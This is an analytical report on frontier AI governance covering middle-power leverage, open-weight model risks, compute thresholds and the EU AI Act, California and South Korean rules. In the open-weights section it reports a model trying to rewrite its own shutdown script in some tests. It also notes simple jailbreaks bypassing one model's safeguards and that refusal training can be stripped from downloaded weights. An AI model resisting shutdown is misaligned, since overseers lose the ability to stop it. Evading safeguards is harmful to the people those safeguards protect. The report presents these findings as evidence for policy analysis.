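Control over electricity is also a poor way to stop a particular model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a company that loses power at one site can continue at another if it has enough spare chips. Most new AI computing is in the United States, so the country best placed to use this lever already has jurisdiction over the leading developers.

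### Should middle powers try to constrain developers at all?

Leicht thinks that middle powers have too little leverage to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models, and that they should stop trying. He has advised them to govern deployment instead, which means preparing their own institutions, companies and workers for models that others build.

Leicht's evidence is partly the AI Act. He thinks the safety chapter of its code of practice is well made, but doubts that the EU will enforce anything very burdensome, since a developer can ask the US administration to intervene. He also thinks European privacy law spread partly because few politicians were paying attention, whereas AI now gets wide attention. In an earlier essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that Washington has little reason to accept outside rules because it can regulate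 its own companies whenever it wants.

He adds that governments have limited influence in Washington, and that trying uses up influence they may need for trade or defence. He also warns that safety advocates who ask a country to use its influence on the world's behalf lose credibility at home, and that their cause starts to look European in the United States. He would rather see advocates help governments defend against AI-enabled crime and attacks, and plan for a future in which income moves from local workers to American AI companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

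*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* surveys what these jurisdictions have done. Most already do what Leicht advises. The great majority of their provisions apply to public purchasing, government use, online platforms and banks, and only the EU and South Korea impose duties that depend on a property of the model itself. But some risks, such as a model's ability to produce sexual images of children, are hard to address through rules on how AI is bought and used.

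The survey also finds less drastic options than confronting Washington. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could give its evaluators that power or refuse to buy a model that fails their tests. These options seem a good answer to Leicht's claim that nothing useful can be done at the model layer. They do not resolve his doubt about enforcement, because a country that has never used a power against an American company cannot know how Washington would respond.

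The June order is a problem for Leicht's advice too. A country that builds its hospitals and tax offices around a frontier model depends on access that another government can cut off. Leicht took this seriously, and according to Reed he now wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest cloud companies were on course to invest in 2026. If it worked, the members would become host states, which have the strongest lever over developers.

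The table shows roughly which states hold which levers. A state can belong in more than one column, and the United States belongs in the first three.

| Lever | Host state | Chip-supplying state | Large market | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | Strong for the US, weaker for China | Strong, but costly to use | Weak | None |
| Jurisdiction over the developer | Strong | Local offices only | Local offices only | Usually none |
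| Market access | Strong | Depends on market size | Strong for paperwork, disputed for the model | Weak alone |
| Public procurement | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, stronger jointly | Weak alone |
| Liability | Strong, but only after harm | Depends on local assets | Depends on local assets | Weak |
| Sites and electricity | Strong | Some, if data centres are there | Some, if data centres are there | Some, if data centres are there |

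## Do freely downloadable models put governance out of reach?

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone who had already downloaded them could have ignored the June order, and the company would not have known who they were. The possibility of publishing weights is one of the main reasons to doubt that rules on frontier developers can work for long. That doubt is mostly justified once the weights are published, but a company must first train the model and decide to publish it, and a law can regulate the company before publication.

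### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can copy the model, share it and run it unmonitored on private machines.

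When someone downloads a model, the filters that check its inputs and outputs stay on the developer's servers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The missing filters can matter even when the user means no harm. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

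The safeguards on some recent open-weight models were weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

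Size is some protection, though not much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 chip has 80:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

35 × $2 an hour = $70 an hour

Most people would therefore use a model this large through a hosting company, and a law could require hosts to look for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. But a criminal group could still afford to rent the chips and run its own copy. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card also catch up with frontier models within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

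### How far behind are they?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models on a common scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The first publicly available closed model to reach 337, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same measure.

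Epoch AI's figure for the lag in cybersecurity is twice as long, at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The two figures differ partly because they concern different models. Epoch made its comparison before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Both figures also include the time since each model's release, because a gap measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so about two months of Epoch's figure built up after its release.

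The gap probably also depends on what the tests cover. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months on its general index. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot also deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

AISI measured the cybersecurity gap differently, giving models 70 short hacking tasks and letting them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into fully. In July it found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new networks, five months after that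 model's release. Moonshot's reduction evidently did not prevent this, although attacking a network takes skills besides writing exploits.

All these estimates could understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

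### What a few months' delay is worth

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, restricting closed models can only delay malicious users' access to these abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

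Suppose open-weight developers reach a given ability six months after the leading closed developer, and publish at once.

| Rule | Public gets the closed model | Public gets open weights | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Two-month review of closed models only | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Two-month review of both | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Ban on the closed model only | Never | Month 6 | – |

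A ban on the closed model keeps the ability from the public for six months, after which anyone can download a model that has it. A review that covers only closed models can leave defenders worse off, because it takes up two of the months when they could have been using the closed model. Giving trusted defenders access during the review would avoid this. The example assumes that open-weight developers don't depend on the closed model. If they distil it, delaying its release delays them too.

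In April, Anthropic used the gap in roughly this way by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scores five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

After a flaw is found, the repair still has to reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between Mozilla publishing a repair for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. Working backwards from the published repairs, GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user visited the attacker's website. Software makers who ship repairs faster would therefore benefit more from any delay.

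Governments could also use the time to test the closed model and warn hospitals, banks and utilities about what is coming. A few months would help much less against a biological threat, since new vaccines and laboratory controls usually take longer than a software update.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights see benefits in publication as well as risks. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) sets out what experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed on at a Carnegie Endowment event in 2024. It calls open release a "positive and enduring feature" of AI and says it speeds up research, spreads technological power and lets independent researchers find and help fix flaws. Some of AISI's safety research needs access to weights.

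Open weights also create price competition. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers, but they also help hospitals and small software companies every day. The price advantage may not last for the most capable models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot charges the same for its new model as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, though half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

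Countries without a frontier developer have a further reason to want open weights. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to send its data abroad, and no foreign government or company can alter the model or switch it off. During the nineteen days without Fable 5, a hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it. This is probably the strongest argument for openness in international policy, because an agreement that ended open release would make these countries more dependent on the United States and China.

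Downloading a model isn't enough to benefit from it, as Bateman and colleagues acknowledge. People also need computers, technical training and a model that works well in their language. A closed model with free support could sometimes do more for a poor country than a downloadable one it cannot afford to run.

### Judging a release by what it adds

Many supporters of openness argue that a regulator should ask how much a release adds to existing risk. If a search engine or an older model gives the same help, keeping the new model private achieves little. Bateman and colleagues adopted this principle, usually called marginal risk, and wanted developers to weigh added benefits in the same way. They did not settle what a release should be compared with.

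How much risk a new model appears to add can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 amateur groups attempt a serious cyberattack each year. Two would succeed with only a search engine, ten with the models already published, and eleven with a new one. The new model adds nine successes compared with the search engine, but only one compared with existing models.

Small additions can accumulate if a regulator compares each release only with previous ones. If it allows any release that adds no more than one success, ten releases in a row can take the total from eleven to twenty-one. A regulator could instead compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, but it would eventually block models that make almost no difference because others have already published something similar. A limit on the total risk would avoid both problems, but nobody can yet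 measure the total well enough to enforce one.

A fair comparison between a downloadable model and a closed one would include the closed model's filters, its monitoring and its owner's ability to ban users. A developer who says only that its downloadable model can do nothing that a closed model cannot already do leaves out these protections.

The record so far gives some support to those who think critics exaggerate the danger. In 2024, Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should have kept private. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Little visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, but a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used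 software followed, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by his view but writes that he is "nervous about it". Part of the wave is good news, since defenders have to find flaws to repair them, and an exploit is only one step in a successful attack. Still, a few quiet weeks after a release are weak evidence that a model is safe when people can use it for years.

### How the rules treat open weights

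Under the EU's AI Act, developers that release a general-purpose model with a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, so a licence that bans commercial use wouldn't qualify.

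The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the full set of duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall could remove the official download page but not the copies people have already downloaded, so the duty to assess and reduce risks before publication matters far more than the power to recall.

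International texts are much vaguer. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. In it, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards, and agree that it should be addressed while preserving the benefits of open weights. They promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy, but they do not promise to test a model without its safeguards before publishing it. Mistral and Hugging Face signed, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not, and neither did China or the United States.

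China's approach matters most here because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transfers of the technology itself, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing. China may therefore end up controlling the publication of models more directly than the EU does, though perhaps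 more to keep its technology than to make it safer.

Some Chinese companies have begun to release their models in stages. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, which is enough time to notice an obvious problem but not to repair much software. MiniMax has gone further with its M4 model. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

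DeepSeek published the most detailed policy on 3 December. It compares each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight one follows standard release procedures. One that matches or beats it needs extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the risk is safely below its limits. It will test every model without filters first, because other people could run it that way.

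DeepSeek's policy is essentially the added-risk test. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The standard also depends on what competitors release. If another developer publishes a model that is better at cyberattacks, a DeepSeek model that previously needed the committee's approval may no longer need it.

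## How can a law decide which models get stricter duties?

DeepSeek's policy sorts the company's own models into those that need extra approval and those that don't. A law has to sort every developer's models, including some whose developers would rather avoid the stricter duties.

Treating all models alike would be hard, because most foundation models pose little danger and safety duties cost money. The EU probably has thousands of modified general-purpose models, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), and many will be minor variations, such as a retailer's chatbot. Suppose a full risk assessment costs €1 million. That adds less than 1% to the cost of a training run in the hundreds of millions, but most of the chatbots would be withdrawn. Regulators also have few technical staff, and examining harmless models leaves them less time for dangerous ones. The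 Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree.

They agree much less about where the category should begin. A law could draw the line by training compute, by what a model can do in tests, by its number of users, or by its developer's size or spending. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and gives sensible standards for comparing them: developers should know early whether the law covers them, the criterion should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result.

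| Line | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Roughly, from chips and electricity | Small but capable models |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Only with access to the model | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Number of users | After release | Not for downloaded copies | Models used only inside a company |
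| Developer's size or spending | Usually before training | From its accounts | Small companies with dangerous models |

The number of users is probably the weakest of these criteria for catastrophic risks. It measures how far a flaw could spread, but it misses internal models such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. User counts are better suited to modest purposes. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* explains that South Korea's draft decree set a threshold of a million daily users, or a certain revenue, to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

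### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. To make a prediction, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

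6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under California's 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should include only the parameters in use. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the EU's threshold. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, so a model close to the frontier probably stayed below the threshold.

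A developer can estimate a model's training compute before renting any chips. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute is fairly easy to define and verify, that it correlates closely with capability among models of the same type, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can also use compute to see which companies are scaling up and to predict roughly what the next models will be able to do.

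### How firm is the line?

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption, but must persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

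The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The presumption gets easier to rebut as a model ages. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Meta would have struggled to show this for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but could easily do so now. The model can still do everything it could then, so lifting the duties makes sense only if defences have improved since.

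South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that its threshold is at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be able to significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, so a Korean regulator has to show more than a large training run. In Europe, the developer has to explain why a large training run shouldn't lead to stricter duties. California's law has no extra criteria and doesn't let a developer above its threshold argue that its model is an exception.

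### When another firm modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens uses about one five-thousandth of that. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third.

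Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if a firm cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. For the largest models, this is far lower than a third of the actual compute. A third of Grok 4's estimated compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a third of 10²⁵ is 3.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that knows how much compute Grok 4 took could therefore use about fifty times as much before crossing the threshold as a firm that does not.

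The larger problem is that dangerous changes can take very little compute. A firm could undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests using far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but most firms will probably treat it as the rule.

California's law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to exceed the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the law.

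European law also gives older models more time. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons wanted the same extension for companies that later modify such models, saying it would be "farcical" for a minor change to trigger duties that did not yet apply to the original model.

### Have the numbers changed since 2025?

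In July 2025 the European Commission raised its rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose from the 10²² FLOP in its draft to 10²³, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Commission left the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk unchanged, though it can change that threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). By April, experts and EU governments had asked for an update to the threshold, which tens of models were likely to pass within months, but the Commission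 had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 51.

American states have moved towards a single definition. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum compute cost of $100 million and also covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Maldonado reports that Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same definition. California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027.

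The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Korea's government cited the American figure when it set its own. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these thresholds, and lawmakers do seem to have mostly copied a number that was already available.

### What training compute misses

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 6 × 10²⁴ eight months later, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ will keep growing quickly. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones. Sara Hooker made an early version of this criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute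 Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls Korea's threshold blunt and favors oversight based on performance.

Models can also become more capable by using more compute when people run them. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason through a question before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that the much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each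 took less compute to train.

Distillation creates a similar gap. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European and American thresholds even if a far larger model generated much of the training data. New York's original provision on distilled models would have covered some of these cases.

It is also unclear what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate data for it. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold only if generating the data counts. SB 53 doesn't mention generated data or failed training runs that have to be restarted. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to exploit such gaps to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that are expensive for both sides and don't improve safety.

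### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safety measures each model needs. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so testing can start while there is still time to change the model. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose these thresholds, acknowledge that nobody has found a technical property of models that works better.

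This is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the line, whose developers lose some time and money and can, in Europe, ask for an exemption. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the line. A law needs another way to reach those, such as the EU's power to designate models, but the Commission has given the criteria for doing so a low priority. A lower line would also help if the first step were cheap, such as only running a standard set of tests, because many more developers could then afford to comply.

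Capability tests would measure what people worry about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that using them instead of compute as the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Such abilities are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which results should cause concern. A compute threshold partly removes the incentive to avoid testing, because a law can require every developer above it to run the tests. Developers could still test half-heartedly, so someone else would have to check their work.

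Maldonado nevertheless wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. Developers would need to see the criteria in advance. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier releases using criteria it has not specified.

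### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms do frontier work.

Some people who favor regulating whole AI companies compare them with banks. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through bad management, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Many AI risks likewise come from the company and not from any particular model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security.

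Rules on the company also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A regulator could require the developer to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or using, including research models it never releases.

For now, the two kinds of line would probably pick out much the same companies. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $225 million on the estimate given earlier, and MiniMax put 23% of its research compute spending into final runs. A developer that divided its budget the same way would spend:

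$225 million ÷ 0.23 ≈ $980 million

This doesn't include salaries, which would take the total over $1 billion. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the compute threshold, but a company will still need to spend a billion dollars to cross the spending threshold.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. A billion-dollar limit would also miss a company that spends only $50 million but trains a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond preparing society to withstand attacks and perhaps restricting who may use or possess such models.

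California already combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Developers that meet only the compute test publish a simpler report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Revenue seems a worse measure than spending, because a start-up can raise billions and train a frontier model before it sells anything.

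Federal officials may also regulate companies. According to an article in Lawfare, they are considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

### When states draw different lines

Different compute thresholds make it hard for governments to accept one another's safety assessments. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could show California the assessment it prepared for the EU. But California doesn't require assessments for models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so Meta, for example, could not offer the EU a Californian assessment of Llama 3.1 405B.

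Two assessments of the same model may also cover different dangers. California's SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that California's main legal categories of harm have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but not a foreign one.

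Most other governments have no comparable line. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in that survey that define general-purpose AI, fifteen rely on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and a power to designate models. A developer can calculate whether it is above 10²⁶, but it may need a lawyer in each of the other fifteen jurisdictions to determine whether its model fits the description.

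The Commission could make recognition easier by raising its threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which would match California's and come close to Korea's. This would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, which both fall between the current threshold and the higher one. Regulators would still have to agree on how to count training compute. If the EU included the compute used to generate training data and California did not, the same model could be above the threshold in one place and below it in the other.

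## What do national and regional laws require, and what do they miss?

Once a developer's model is above a threshold, its legal duties depend on where it operates. The EU requires it to test the model and reduce the risks. California mainly requires it to publish a safety plan and follow it. China checks services before the public can use them, and most other governments have so far issued little more than guidance.

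### The EU's rules for models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The main provision, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, and requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

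A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, and to keep developing, selling or using it only if they find those risks acceptable. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

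The code has limited legal weight. A developer can cite it as evidence of compliance, but only an official technical standard would create a legal presumption that the developer complies, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to companies that have not signed it.

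The same amendments postponed the rules on high-risk uses and left the dates for models alone. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the new timetable:

| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

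High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The maker of the job-ranking tool has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the developer of the underlying model has had duties since 2025. Legislators delayed the rules on uses largely because the technical standards were late, not because they decided models matter more. But people who think hiring tools and credit scores do more harm today than frontier models have reason to dislike the later deadlines for uses.

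The amendments also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images and systems that could foreseeably do so because they lack adequate safeguards. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026. Unlike most AI bans, this one depends partly on what a system can do, not only on how someone uses it.

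### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, the Office can request documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission's *Article 92* page says the Office can demand access for these tests, including to source code. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

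The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million. The 2026 amendments also gave the office sole authority over products that a company builds on its own model (European Commission, *Article 75*), so one regulator can examine both GPT-5 and ChatGPT.

The EU's AI Office has few people to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began. The office sent its first requests to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. That is about one evaluator per company. The office also has outside help from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models and has a contract to advise it on assessing loss-of-control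 risk.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the EU considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. It also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisation.

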